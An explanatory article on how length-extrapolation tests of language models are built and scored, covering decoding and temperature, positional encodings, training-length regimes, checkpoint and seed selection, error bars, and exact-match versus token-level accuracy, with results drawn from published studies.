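# Testing language models on longer sequences than they were trained on: how length splits and decoding choices shape the result

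## What length extrapolation is and how a language model produces text

Length extrapolation means running a language model on sequences longer than any in its training data. Addition is a simple way to test it. Researchers train a small model on sums of numbers with up to 10 digits, check that it answers new sums of that size almost without error, and then give it 20-digit numbers. Length can be counted in different ways. If each digit and symbol counts as one unit, the longest training problem has 22 units and its answer has at most 11, while the new problem has 42 and its answer has at most 21. The rule for adding is the same at both sizes. A model that stays accurate on the longer sums shows length generalisation. The greatest length in a model's training data is called its training window.

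A high score at 20 digits would be strong evidence that the model has learned a rule. Memory cannot explain it, since there are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers and none of them occurred in training. It would not be proof, however. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) describes earlier experiments on the Neural GPU, a network for learning algorithms. A few training runs produced models that could handle 2,000-digit numbers, but every trained model failed on some highly regular inputs only a few digits long. Random test numbers will also almost never catch a model that works out each carry from a window of nearby columns and ignores everything further off. This is because a carry travels far only through columns that each sum to exactly 9, and a random column does so one time in ten. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer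 Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) puts the chance of failure for such a model below 1 in 10^(n−1) after training on n digits, which is one in a billion for n = 10.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a wrong rule that happens to fit the training lengths. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on sums of four-digit and five-digit numbers. They found that a model trained on n digits had learned to add the last n digits of each number and ignore the rest. Given 91234 + 15678, a four-digit model answers 6912 instead of 106912. This rule and true addition give the same answer to every sum in training, so the model can't tell from the data which is correct. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language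 Models* with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Their models seemed to count all the ones in a single step instead of tracking odd and even along the string. Accuracy was perfect for counts inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it.

A model can also fail on longer sequences because of an unlucky random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on sums of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs scored above 98% at 100 digits. The runs differed only in the seed, which here set the starting weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths, but their scores at 100 digits varied widely. One failed run is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture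 can do. Even a series of failed runs doesn't show that the architecture can't represent the rule. *ALTA* (2024) describes an addition program compiled directly into a transformer's weights, without any training, that added numbers of 1 to 50 digits with no errors.

The last possibility is that the model's predictions were good enough to give the right answer, but the method the test used to turn them into text failed to produce it. A single step of generation shows how this can happen.

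### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a token as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a smaller fragment; in addition experiments it is usually a single digit. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. At each step it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers h, and it holds a learned list w_i, of the same size, for every token i in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, summing, and adding a learned constant b_i gives the token's score, or logit:

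z_i = w_i · h + b_i

Logits can be negative and do not sum to one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the temperature T sets how sharply the probabilities favour the top scores:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is partway through a sum, the correct next digit is 7, and only three tokens are possible: "7" with score 2, "6" with score 1, and the end token, which stops the output, with score 0. At temperature T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.107, gives the probabilities. At T = 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential is taken, which makes "7" more likely and the other two tokens less likely.

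| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 1 |
| "6" | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0 |
| end token | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

At a given temperature, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores: p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T). The margin is the gap between the scores of the correct token and the highest-scoring incorrect token. In this example the margin is 1, so "7" is 2.7 times as probable as "6" at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and about 22,000 times at T = 0.1. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually takes the top token.

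Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) pictures the probabilities as pieces of a line one unit long. Sampling throws a dart at the line, greedy decoding takes the largest piece, and temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. In the example, greedy decoding writes the correct digit, while sampling at T = 1 goes wrong one time in three, even though the model's scores are identical in both cases. The chance of at least one such error grows with the length of the answer.

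In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p sampling as a compromise for open-ended writing. They blamed the incoherence of sampled text on tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold a substantial share of the total probability. Their method keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and samples from the set. In the example, with p = 0.9 and T = 1, the method keeps "7" and "6", whose probabilities total 0.910, and rescales them to 0.731 and 0.269. This excludes the end token, so the model cannot stop at this step.

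Whatever rule picks the token, the program appends it to the text and the model computes new scores from the longer text. In this free-running generation, a wrong digit becomes part of the input for every later digit. The loop runs until the program picks the end token or the output reaches a limit, which Holtzman and colleagues set at 200 tokens. The model scores the end token alongside the digits, so it can also get a long sum wrong by stopping too early or too late.

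### The architectures

A transformer makes its predictions using attention, which scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one and averages their contents, weighted by those scores. The original design had no built-in way to represent token order, so, as *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) explains, its designers gave each token a vector that depends on its position in the sequence, called an absolute positional encoding. If a model learns these vectors, it has no trained vector for positions beyond the training window. The designers instead chose vectors computed from sine waves, which exist for every position, hoping they would carry over to longer sequences. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) found that they barely did. They trained a model with these vectors on 512-token passages of Wikipedia text, and its predictions improved with up to 20 extra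 tokens, stayed level up to about 50, and then got worse.

Rotary encoding, now common, rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their positions, so that the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens. Different components of each vector rotate at different speeds. The slowest never complete a turn within the training window, so longer sequences produce angles that did not occur in training. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a 345-million-parameter transformer with a training window of 8,000 tokens. On finding one planted item in a long text, it scored 100% at 8,000 tokens and 0% at 16,000. They then rescaled the rotation speeds and the attention temperature (which sharpens attention inside the model and is unrelated to the T above), without changing the trained weights. The score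 rose to 99% at 16,000 tokens and was 44% at 128,000. Evidently the trained weights could still support retrieval at 16,000 tokens, but the original positional encoding no longer worked at that length.

Some transformers have no positional encoding. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, and the model can recover order from that. Evidence on how well this works on long sequences is mixed. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared five schemes on ten tasks with 107-million-parameter models, and the models without an encoding ranked best overall. In addition experiments by Zhou and colleagues, models with a newer learned encoding called FIRE clearly outperformed models without an encoding. Hu and colleagues tested a model without positional encoding whose attention selects only parts of the text, and its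 score fell from 99% at 8,000 tokens to 44% at 32,000.

A recurrent network summarises the text so far in a single fixed-size hidden state, which it updates token by token, whereas a transformer can look back over the whole text at each step. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) argue that this constraint helps recurrent networks handle longer sequences, because it pushes them towards learning one small update that they can repeat any number of times. They found that transformers tended to learn separate solutions for separate lengths. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a recurrent state, but their update is simpler and easier to run in parallel during training. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that a Mamba model trained on multiplication with up to 20 digits in the first number stayed accurate up to 1,000 digits, though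 it wrote out intermediate steps and used an external tool. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues note that most existing state-space models also fail on longer sequences when they have to track a changing state.

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can spend more passes on a longer problem without extra weights. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. The best runs stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others became inaccurate just past them. The standard deviation between runs in average accuracy on the longer sums was 9 to 12 percentage points for looped models and less than 1 for ordinary transformers, which failed more uniformly.

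Diffusion language models generate text without a fixed left-to-right order. In the common masked form, generation starts from a block of blank positions. The network predicts all the blanks at once, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until the block is full. The user often sets the block size beforehand, so the length of the output depends partly on that setting.

### Why test on length

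Long problems are scarce in real data. Anil and colleagues point to collections of formal proofs and worked mathematics solutions, where the number of examples drops quickly with length, so a model trained on such data needs to apply what it learns from short examples to long ones. Length is also unusually convenient to vary, because a short program can generate any number of new test items and compute their answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues drew training lengths evenly from 1 to 20 and test lengths from 1 to 40, so one procedure produced both seen and unseen lengths. Length also lets researchers measure exactly how far a test item is from the training data. A 20-digit sum is twice as long as a 10-digit one, whereas the distance between a legal contract and a news article is hard to measure.

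That number makes results look more comparable than they are. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) lists addition results as pairs of trained and tested digits, including 8 to 9, 10 to 12, 40 to 50 and 4 to 26, but notes that the settings differ; the jump from 4 to 26 needed a less natural way of writing the problem. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) went from 10 digits to 100 by retraining the model in rounds on its own answers to slightly longer sums, so each round extrapolated only a little. Even the same split can give very different results. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports 0% at 100 digits for a standard transformer trained on up to 40, while the best run of Zhou and colleagues passed 98% at the same lengths. The standard transformer used learned absolute positions, most of which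 were never trained, whereas Zhou and colleagues' model wrote its digits in reverse order, with markers showing which digits belong together.

The scoring differs too. Lee and colleagues decode greedily and require every token to be correct. Kuo and colleagues also require the end token, but their main measure uses the correct answer to pick the best number of loops for each problem. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports addition scores with a gold prefix, meaning that the model receives the correct digits so far at every step, so its earlier mistakes cannot affect later predictions. Its ordinary transformer, trained on 1 to 8 digits, still fell to 58.6% at nine digits, and by 32 digits every model in the comparison averaged between 15% and 17%. Sampling errors cannot explain this drop, so most of it must come from the model. For most published length tests, it is still unclear how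 much of a measured drop comes from the model and how much from the measurement.

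## Building a test that trains on short sequences and tests on long ones

Some of this uncertainty comes from choices made before the model produces any tokens. The test's designer must decide what to count as length, which lengths to train on, how far beyond them to test, and which of several trained networks to score. Each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### What counts as length

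Papers on addition usually measure length in digits, but a digit can take up one token or several. Zhou and colleagues put a marker letter before each digit, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 and every number takes twice as many tokens. In *Position as Probability*, Lee (2025) trained a model to write out its working, listing the two digits, the carry and the result for every column, with a comma between columns. A three-digit sum in this format takes 19 output tokens, only three of which are the answer. Going from 10 to 20 digits adds 10 tokens to a bare answer and 60 to an answer with this working, so two papers that both report "10 to 20 digits" can test very different ranges of positions.

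Splitting the data by output length gives a different test from splitting it by input length, because a short input can have a long output. SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, pairs simple commands with the actions a robot should take. Its commands have one to nine tokens, and its action sequences have one to 48 (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020, *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*). One extra word can add many actions. For example, "walk around left" takes eight actions (four turns, each followed by a step), and "walk around left thrice" takes 24.

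Anil and colleagues define length in a way that doesn't depend on notation. They describe a task as an initial state followed by operations that change it, and length is the number of changes. In parity, the state is "odd" or "even", and only a one changes it. The parity models that seemed to count ones came from a test of this definition in which every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. The models failed outside the training range even more sharply than when the strings themselves grew. Their accuracy jumped between about 100% and 0% from one count to the next, because they gave one answer when ones clearly outnumbered zeros and the other when zeros outnumbered ones. A test using only even counts could have shown perfect generalisation on one side of the training range and total failure on the other.

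The number of operations may still be the wrong measure for a transformer, which can process many operations in parallel. Anil and colleagues also trained a model on short programs that assign true or false to a series of variables, and asked it for the value of the last one. Depth, the length of the longest chain of assignments that the answer depends on, was the better measure here. The model trained on programs of up to 16 lines and did well on longer ones if their depth stayed within the training range. Test designers can easily record tokens, operations and depth for every item, then check which best predicts the errors.

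### Which lengths to train on

A training set with a maximum length of 20 might contain only sequences of length 20, or an even mix of lengths, or mostly short sequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared these options on modular addition, in which a model reads a list of integers from 0 to m − 1 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by m. With m = 2, this is parity. They used maximum lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 30 and three training regimes:

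- **Fixed:** every sequence has the maximum length.
- **Uniform:** each sequence's length is a random draw from 2 up to the maximum, all equally likely.
- **Short-to-long:** the training set uses up all the sequences of one length before it moves on to the next.

They then tested each model at twice the maximum length and rescaled the accuracies so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The usual formula is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. For parity, a raw accuracy of 80% becomes 0.60.

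The transformer failed in every regime. For maximum lengths of 5, 10 and 20, its score never rose above 0.04. The results for an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its state keeps, depended heavily on the regime. These are its scores when the training data gave only the final answer:

| Regime | m | Train to 5, test at 10 | Train to 10, test at 20 | Train to 20, test at 40 |
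|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Uniform | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short-to-long | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fixed | 5 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Short-to-long | 5 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fixed regime did badly here, probably because a model trained only on the final totals of 20-number lists gets no direct evidence of what the total should be after five numbers. When the training data gave the running total at every number, the LSTM scored 0.99 or 1.00 in the fixed regime for every m. Each list of 20 then also served as a training example for all the shorter lengths. The running totals helped little when the model had to write them after reading the whole list. Its scores were 0.18 or lower, and Ebrahimi and colleagues think this is because the LSTM cannot hold the whole list in its fixed-size state.

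The amount of data also changes with the maximum length. There are only 32 possible bit strings of length five, so the score of 0.09 in the first row comes from a model that trained on fewer than 32 strings. A cap on the size of the training set, here 16 million sequences, can also keep long sequences out of it entirely. With m = 100 there are about a million lists of two or three numbers and 100 million lists of four, so a short-to-long training set never gets past length four, whatever its nominal maximum. With running totals at every number, the LSTM scored 0.95, 0.16 and 0.05 in this regime for nominal maximums of 5, 10 and 20. If the test lists had 10, 20 and 40 numbers, as the different scores suggest, they were 2.5, 5 and 10 times as long as the longest training lists. A state-space model whose whole update depends on the current input scored 1.00 in all three cases.

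The gap between 0.93 and 0.00 for m = 5 and a maximum length of 10 has no such explanation. All 12 million possible lists fit under the cap, and Ebrahimi and colleagues say that the uniform and short-to-long regimes differ only in the order of the samples. The order may matter, or one training run may have been unlucky. We can't tell which from the published table, because it gives only one number per setting.

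Training one model on mixed lengths can also take more data than training a separate model for each length. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the number of examples one model needed to learn every length up to 10, with m = 5, with the total needed by separate models that each learned a single length. For transformers that wrote out the running totals after the list, the separate models together needed 28% as much data as the single model. For recurrent networks, the single model needed far less data than the separate models combined, except when the networks had to write the totals after the list. Models generalised to longer sequences in the same settings where training on one length helped with the others.

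A designer with a limited budget also has to choose between more sequences and longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derived a bound on the error rate at any length beyond the training window:

error ≤ constant / (N × a(K))

N is the number of training strings and K is their maximum length. C is a threshold length that depends on the size of the model and the complexity of the rule. If a learned model matches the true rule on every string up to length C, it matches the rule on all strings. The term a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet.

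With s = 2 and C = 10, every trial has to succeed at K = 10, so a(K) is 1/1024. At K = 20 it is 0.588. Doubling the length of the training strings therefore lowers the bound as much as collecting 600 times as many strings. Doubling it again to 40 raises a(K) only to nearly 1, so beyond K = 20 it is better to collect more strings. The proof covers transformers without positional encoding that compute with limited numerical precision, and it assumes an idealised training procedure. Henry and colleagues also trained real models and tested them at five times the training length, and the results supported the prediction.

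### How far beyond training to test

Papers often report how far a model generalises as a ratio to its training length, such as 2.5 for a model trained on up to 40 digits that works on up to 100. This ratio can change with the training length. Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on up to 10, 20, 30 and 40 digits. The first did not generalise beyond 10 digits, and the others reached 25, 45 and 100, which are ratios of 1.25, 1.5 and 2.5. The models trained on shorter sequences had lower ratios despite having more data, from 120 million examples for the 10-digit model down to 30 million for the 40-digit one. The ratio of 2.5 is therefore a poor summary of how far the architecture generalises.

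The choice of test lengths can also decide which of two models looks better. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, Fujii and Yamakita (2026) modified a state-space model to track operations whose order matters. The input is a series of swaps between neighbouring objects in a row of five, and the model must give the resulting arrangement. They trained versions with and without rotary positional encoding on up to 64 swaps and tested them on up to 2,048. The table gives the accuracy after the final swap, in percent, over five training runs.

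| Swaps | With rotary: mean | Min | Max | Without rotary: mean | Min | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 128 | 99.77 | 98.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 256 | 82.66 | 24.41 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 512 | 55.31 | 11.33 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1,024 | 19.61 | 3.12 | 53.12 | 91.52 | 57.62 | 100.00 |
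| 2,048 | 3.16 | 1.95 | 6.45 | 67.30 | 4.49 | 100.00 |

A test that stopped at 128 swaps would have found almost no difference between the two versions. At 512 they are 45 points apart. The version without rotary encoding is perfect up to that length, so its limits only appear in the last two rows. The other version is close to guessing at 2,048 swaps, and testing it at greater lengths would add nothing. (Guessing gives 1.7% here. There are 120 arrangements, but after any given number of swaps only 60 of them are possible.)

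A single average over all the longer lengths hides this and depends on where the test stops. For the version with rotary encoding, the average over 128, 256 and 512 swaps is 79%, and adding the last two lengths lowers it to 52%. It is safer to report accuracy at each length, starting inside the training window and continuing until accuracy has clearly fallen or the budget runs out.

### What else changes with length

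Lake and Baroni's length split of SCAN is a well-known test that changes more than length. Models train on the 16,990 commands whose answers have up to 22 actions and are tested on the 3,920 commands with longer answers, up to 48 actions. Newman and colleagues report that the best neural network that generated its answers token by token reached 20.8%. They also describe a flaw that earlier work had identified. Commands such as "walk around left thrice", with "walk", "jump", "look" or "run" and either direction, take 24 actions on their own, so none of them can appear in training. About 80% of the test items contain such a command. In training, models see "around" and "thrice" together only after "turn", as in "turn around left thrice", which takes just 12 actions. Models may therefore score low because they cannot extend the pattern to the other four verbs, rather than because they cannot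 handle long outputs.

Newman and colleagues made ten further splits with cutoffs from 24 to 40 actions. In the standard evaluation, an LSTM scored 16% at the original cutoff of 22, 8% at 24, 26% at 25 and 61% at 26. Moving the cutoff from 22 to 26 nearly quadrupled the score, mainly because the training set then included examples of the missing template. Scores did not rise steadily beyond that, with 45% at a cutoff of 33 and 85% at 40. Part of the remaining error comes from models ending their output too early.

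Length also changes the mix of easy and hard items, even when every item comes from the same random process. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, generated sequences in which each token depends at random on earlier ones. They measured a sequence's difficulty by its information content, −log P, where P is the probability that the process generates it. Every additional token with a probability below 1 raises this number, so average difficulty rises with length, and the simple sequences that were common in training become rare or disappear.

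If each step follows the common pattern with probability 0.8, about half of all three-step sequences contain only common steps, compared with 11% of 10-step sequences and about 0.1% of 30-step sequences. A model that had learned only the common pattern would do fairly well on short sequences and fail on nearly all long ones, even though length itself didn't cause the errors. Gong and colleagues saw this kind of partial learning during training, when their model with a single attention layer quickly became perfect on simple sequences and then stopped improving on complex ones.

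### Isolating the effect of length

One way to separate length from difficulty is to test on shorter sequences as well as longer ones. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained transformers to edit strings of 11 to 15 characters, then tested them on shorter and longer strings. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of their six tasks.

| Task | 0–10 characters | 11–15 characters | 16–20 characters |
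|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Add a character at the end | 59.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove the last character | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse the string | 0.0 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

Copying eight characters is no harder than copying 12, so difficulty can't explain the failures on short strings. Unseen positions can't explain them either, because every position in an eight-character string also occurs in a 12-character one. Variš and Bojar conclude that the models had learned to produce outputs of the lengths in their training data. They found the same in English-to-Czech translation, where a model trained only on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long when the correct ones had at most 10 tokens.

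Another option is to vary length and the number of operations independently. Fujii and Yamakita did this with a shell game, in which a model watches a ball disappear under one of five cups, follows the cups as they swap places, and then points to the ball. Each episode has a fixed number of time slots, and a slot without a swap lasts just as long as one with a swap. They trained on episodes of 213 frames with up to 16 swaps, and tested on episodes of 213 and 405 frames. The results for unmodified Mamba-3 models, in percent and averaged over three runs, make it possible to compare the two effects:

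| Swaps | One block, 213 frames | One block, 405 frames | Four blocks, 213 frames | Four blocks, 405 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 49 | 35 | 95 | 88 |
| 8 | 37 | 27 | 76 | 70 |
| 16 | 24 | 19 | 46 | 35 |

With no swaps, the model only has to remember where the ball started. The one-block model did this perfectly in 213-frame episodes but failed 30% of the time in 405-frame episodes, so the longer length must have caused the drop. The four-block model lost most of its accuracy because of the swaps. Going from 0 to 16 swaps at the original length lowered its accuracy by 54 points, while nearly doubling the length at a fixed number of swaps lowered it by at most 11. If the test had used only long episodes with many swaps, both models would have scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, and the effects of length and swaps would have been indistinguishable.

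A designer can also choose a task in which longer items contain nothing new. Newman and colleagues used strings of nested brackets with a limit on nesting depth, so a longer string goes through the same depths as a short one, but more often. They made the training strings long enough to reach every depth at least three times on average, then tested on strings ten times as long. The distance between an opening bracket and its closing bracket can still grow, so they computed accuracy separately for each distance before averaging. With a dataset like SCAN, whose content is already fixed, a designer can instead move the length cutoff until every template occurs in training, or report results for each template.

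For natural language, Variš and Bojar built training examples of 51 to 60 tokens by joining sentences of up to 10, 20 or 30 tokens. These examples cover the same positions and output lengths as real long sentences but contain no connections between distant words. Models trained on the joined 20- and 30-token sentences translated long sentences about as well as a model trained on real ones. The model trained on joined 10-token sentences did clearly worse and began to fall behind at around 40 tokens. Much of the difficulty with long sentences therefore seems to come from unfamiliar length, although a model also needs some training on connections longer than 10 tokens.

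A length test should check separately whether unseen positions cause the errors. Anil and colleagues trained models to solve parity step by step and padded every input and worked solution with dummy tokens, so that short and long problems took up the same number of positions. The padding also kept the bit the model needed at a familiar distance. This helped, but large errors remained, so positions were only part of the problem. They then measured accuracy on the early steps alone. The first ten steps should be equally easy whether the input has 10 bits or 30, yet the models made more errors on them when the input was longer than in training. They concluded that the main cause was the additional irrelevant bits, which drew attention away from the right one.

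Zhou and colleagues used a different method to avoid testing models on unfamiliar position numbers. During training, they gave tokens random position numbers, kept in order, from a range larger than the test would need, so even short sums included large position numbers. This method changes the training as well as the test. It greatly improved models with the FIRE encoding but made models with another learned encoding much worse. Anyone who uses it should therefore treat it as part of the model and apply it in every condition of a comparison.

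### Which trained model to test

Repeated runs of the same training recipe often produce networks that perform similarly at the training lengths but very differently at longer ones. Zhou and colleagues ran addition training ten times, and every run had a training loss close to zero after 10,000 steps. At 100 digits, the best run exceeded 98% accuracy, but two runs had accuracy near zero, and the researchers had to exclude them from their error analysis at that length. They also combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. Accuracy varied a great deal between orderings even with the same starting weights, although some starting weights gave good results with almost any ordering. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the variation only slightly.

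Training settings have a similar effect. Anil and colleagues found that models with the same architecture and data, and about the same loss at the training lengths, could perform very differently on longer strings depending on the learning rate and batch size. Tuning these settings on short sequences therefore gives a designer almost no information about which will work best on long ones.

Because of this variation, "the accuracy of the model" can mean several things. The best of ten runs shows what a training recipe can produce, while the average shows what to expect from a single run. A comparison that mixes the two is unfair. In their main results chart, Zhou and colleagues plotted the best of ten runs for their own method and one earlier method, next to published figures for three others. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a task as learned at a given amount of data if at least one of 15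 runs succeeded, using five seeds at each of three learning rates. This is a sensible way to test whether a task can be learned from that much data, but it doesn't measure how often learning succeeds.

Within a single run, the designer also has to choose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network at one point in training. Accuracy on long sequences can rise and fall between checkpoints while accuracy on short ones stays at 100%. If the designer picks the checkpoint with the best score on the long test sequences, that score no longer measures performance on unseen lengths, because the designer used those sequences to choose the model, even though the model never trained on them. Part of the score is also luck that would not repeat on new items or in a new run.

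Once the training loss had fallen below a threshold, Lee tested the model every 1,000 steps on 1,000 held-out examples, for up to 150,000 steps. The charts show the average of the three highest accuracies from the whole of training. If a model's accuracy at some length averaged 50% over 100 checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the checkpoints varied independently, the average of the top three would be about 72%. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbours, so the true gain is probably smaller, but averaging only the top three never gives a lower accuracy than averaging all the checkpoints.

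Lee treated the baseline transformer in the same way, but that doesn't make the comparison fair, because this procedure greatly raises the score of a model whose accuracy swings widely and does nothing for one that stays near zero. If the top three checkpoints also differ from one test length to the next, the resulting curve doesn't show the performance of any single network. The bands around the lines in the charts are a fixed margin of 10% and don't measure variation between runs.

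The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint before testing on any long sequences. Fujii and Yamakita used the final checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy on new sequences of the training lengths is also legitimate, but it helps little once that accuracy reaches 100%, and it can end training too soon. In some of Zhou and colleagues' runs, accuracy on long sums rose suddenly late in training while accuracy on short sums stayed the same. If training had stopped when accuracy on short sums was perfect, they would have missed the improvement and recorded a failure to generalise. It is better to fix the number of training steps in advance and use the same rule for every model in a comparison.

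A designer who wants to use longer sequences to choose settings can set aside some lengths for that purpose. For example, a model could train on numbers of up to 40 digits, with 41 to 60 digits used to choose the settings and checkpoint, and 61 to 100 digits used for a single final test. That test fairly measures accuracy at 61 to 100 digits for a method that needs some examples of up to 60 digits.

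### Error bars for items and for seeds

Any test uses a limited number of items, and a different random sample would give a slightly different score. If a model has accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A rough 95% interval is two standard errors each way, from 72% to 88%. A second model that scores 86% on another 100 items is not clearly better, since the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. With 1,000 items per length, as in Zhou and colleagues' test, the standard error at 80% falls to 1.3 points. Giving every model the same items also helps, because an unusually hard sample then affects them all.

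These error bars show how one trained network's score would vary with new test items, but not how it would vary if someone trained the network again. Claims about architectures or training methods depend on the variation between training runs, which can be far larger on long sequences. In Fujii and Yamakita's results at 256 swaps, the model with rotary encoding averaged 82.66% over five runs, with a minimum of 24.41% and a maximum of 100%. All five runs used the same 512 test sequences, so the standard error from the choice of items is about 1.7 points. The published mean, minimum and maximum imply a standard deviation between runs of about 33 points, which gives the mean a standard error of about 15 points (33/√5).

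Using a hundred times as many test items would cut the 1.7 points to 0.17 but leave the 15 points unchanged. Only more training runs can reduce the 15 points, and halving them would take 20 runs instead of five. Many papers have large test sets but only three to five seeds because a new test item takes a fraction of a second to run, while a new seed requires a full training run.

With so few runs, the mean and standard error can mislead. Two standard errors above the mean of 82.66% is well over 100%, which is impossible, and the mean doesn't describe a typical run, because one run failed badly and the other four averaged 97%. A clearer example comes from the shell game, where Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model that Fujii and Yamakita included for comparison, had a mean of 73.62% over three runs in the standard condition. Two of those runs were perfect, and the third always predicted the middle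 cup. A reader who saw only the mean would wrongly assume that a typical run was right about three times in four. Plotting each run as a separate line avoids this problem.

More seeds also make a test more likely to catch an occasional failure. If a recipe fails in one run out of five, three runs will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the recipe will look reliable. With ten runs, the chance of missing the failure falls to 11%.

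## Scoring long outputs: exact match, token accuracy and perplexity

The error bars above assume that each item is scored as right or wrong. But a long answer can be partly right, and how a test scores such answers can make a sharp drop in performance look gradual.

### Three scores for one wrong answer

Suppose a model has to copy nine digits and then stop. The correct output has ten tokens, 7 2 9 4 0 8 1 5 3 and the end token. The model writes a 6 in place of the 4 but gets the rest right. Exact match requires every token to be correct, so the score is 0. Token accuracy is the share of positions that match the correct output, here 9 out of 10. The share of tokens produced correctly before the first error is 3 out of 10, because the error is at the fourth token.

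| Output | Exact match | Token accuracy | Share before first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 2 9 4 0 8 1 5 3 end | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 2 9 **6** 0 8 1 5 3 end | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 7 2 9 0 8 1 5 3 end (skips the 4) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 2 9 4 0 8 1 5 end (stops early) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Token accuracy compares the output with the target position by position. If a model copying 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 0 gets only the 4 wrong, it scores 0.9. If it skips the 4, which is no worse a mistake, every later token moves one place forward and the score drops to 0.3. A low token accuracy can therefore mean many mistakes or a single one that shifts the tokens after it.

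Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, reported two of these scores side by side. They called exact match "coarse" accuracy and the share before the first error "fine" accuracy:

coarse = (number of fully correct sequences) / (number of sequences)

fine = average over sequences of (correct tokens before the first error) / (length of the target)

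The target length includes the end token. One study trained LSTMs on sequences of 8 to 64 random symbols from an alphabet of 128, then tested them with greedy decoding on 1,000 sequences of 65 to 128 symbols. Some of the LSTMs had an added memory that worked like a stack or a queue. The tasks included copying a sequence, reversing it, and swapping the two symbols in each neighbouring pair.

| Task and model | Coarse, 8–64 | Coarse, 65–128 | Fine, 8–64 | Fine, 65–128 |
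|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, 4-layer LSTM | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Reversal, 8-layer LSTM | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Pair swapping, 2-layer LSTM | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
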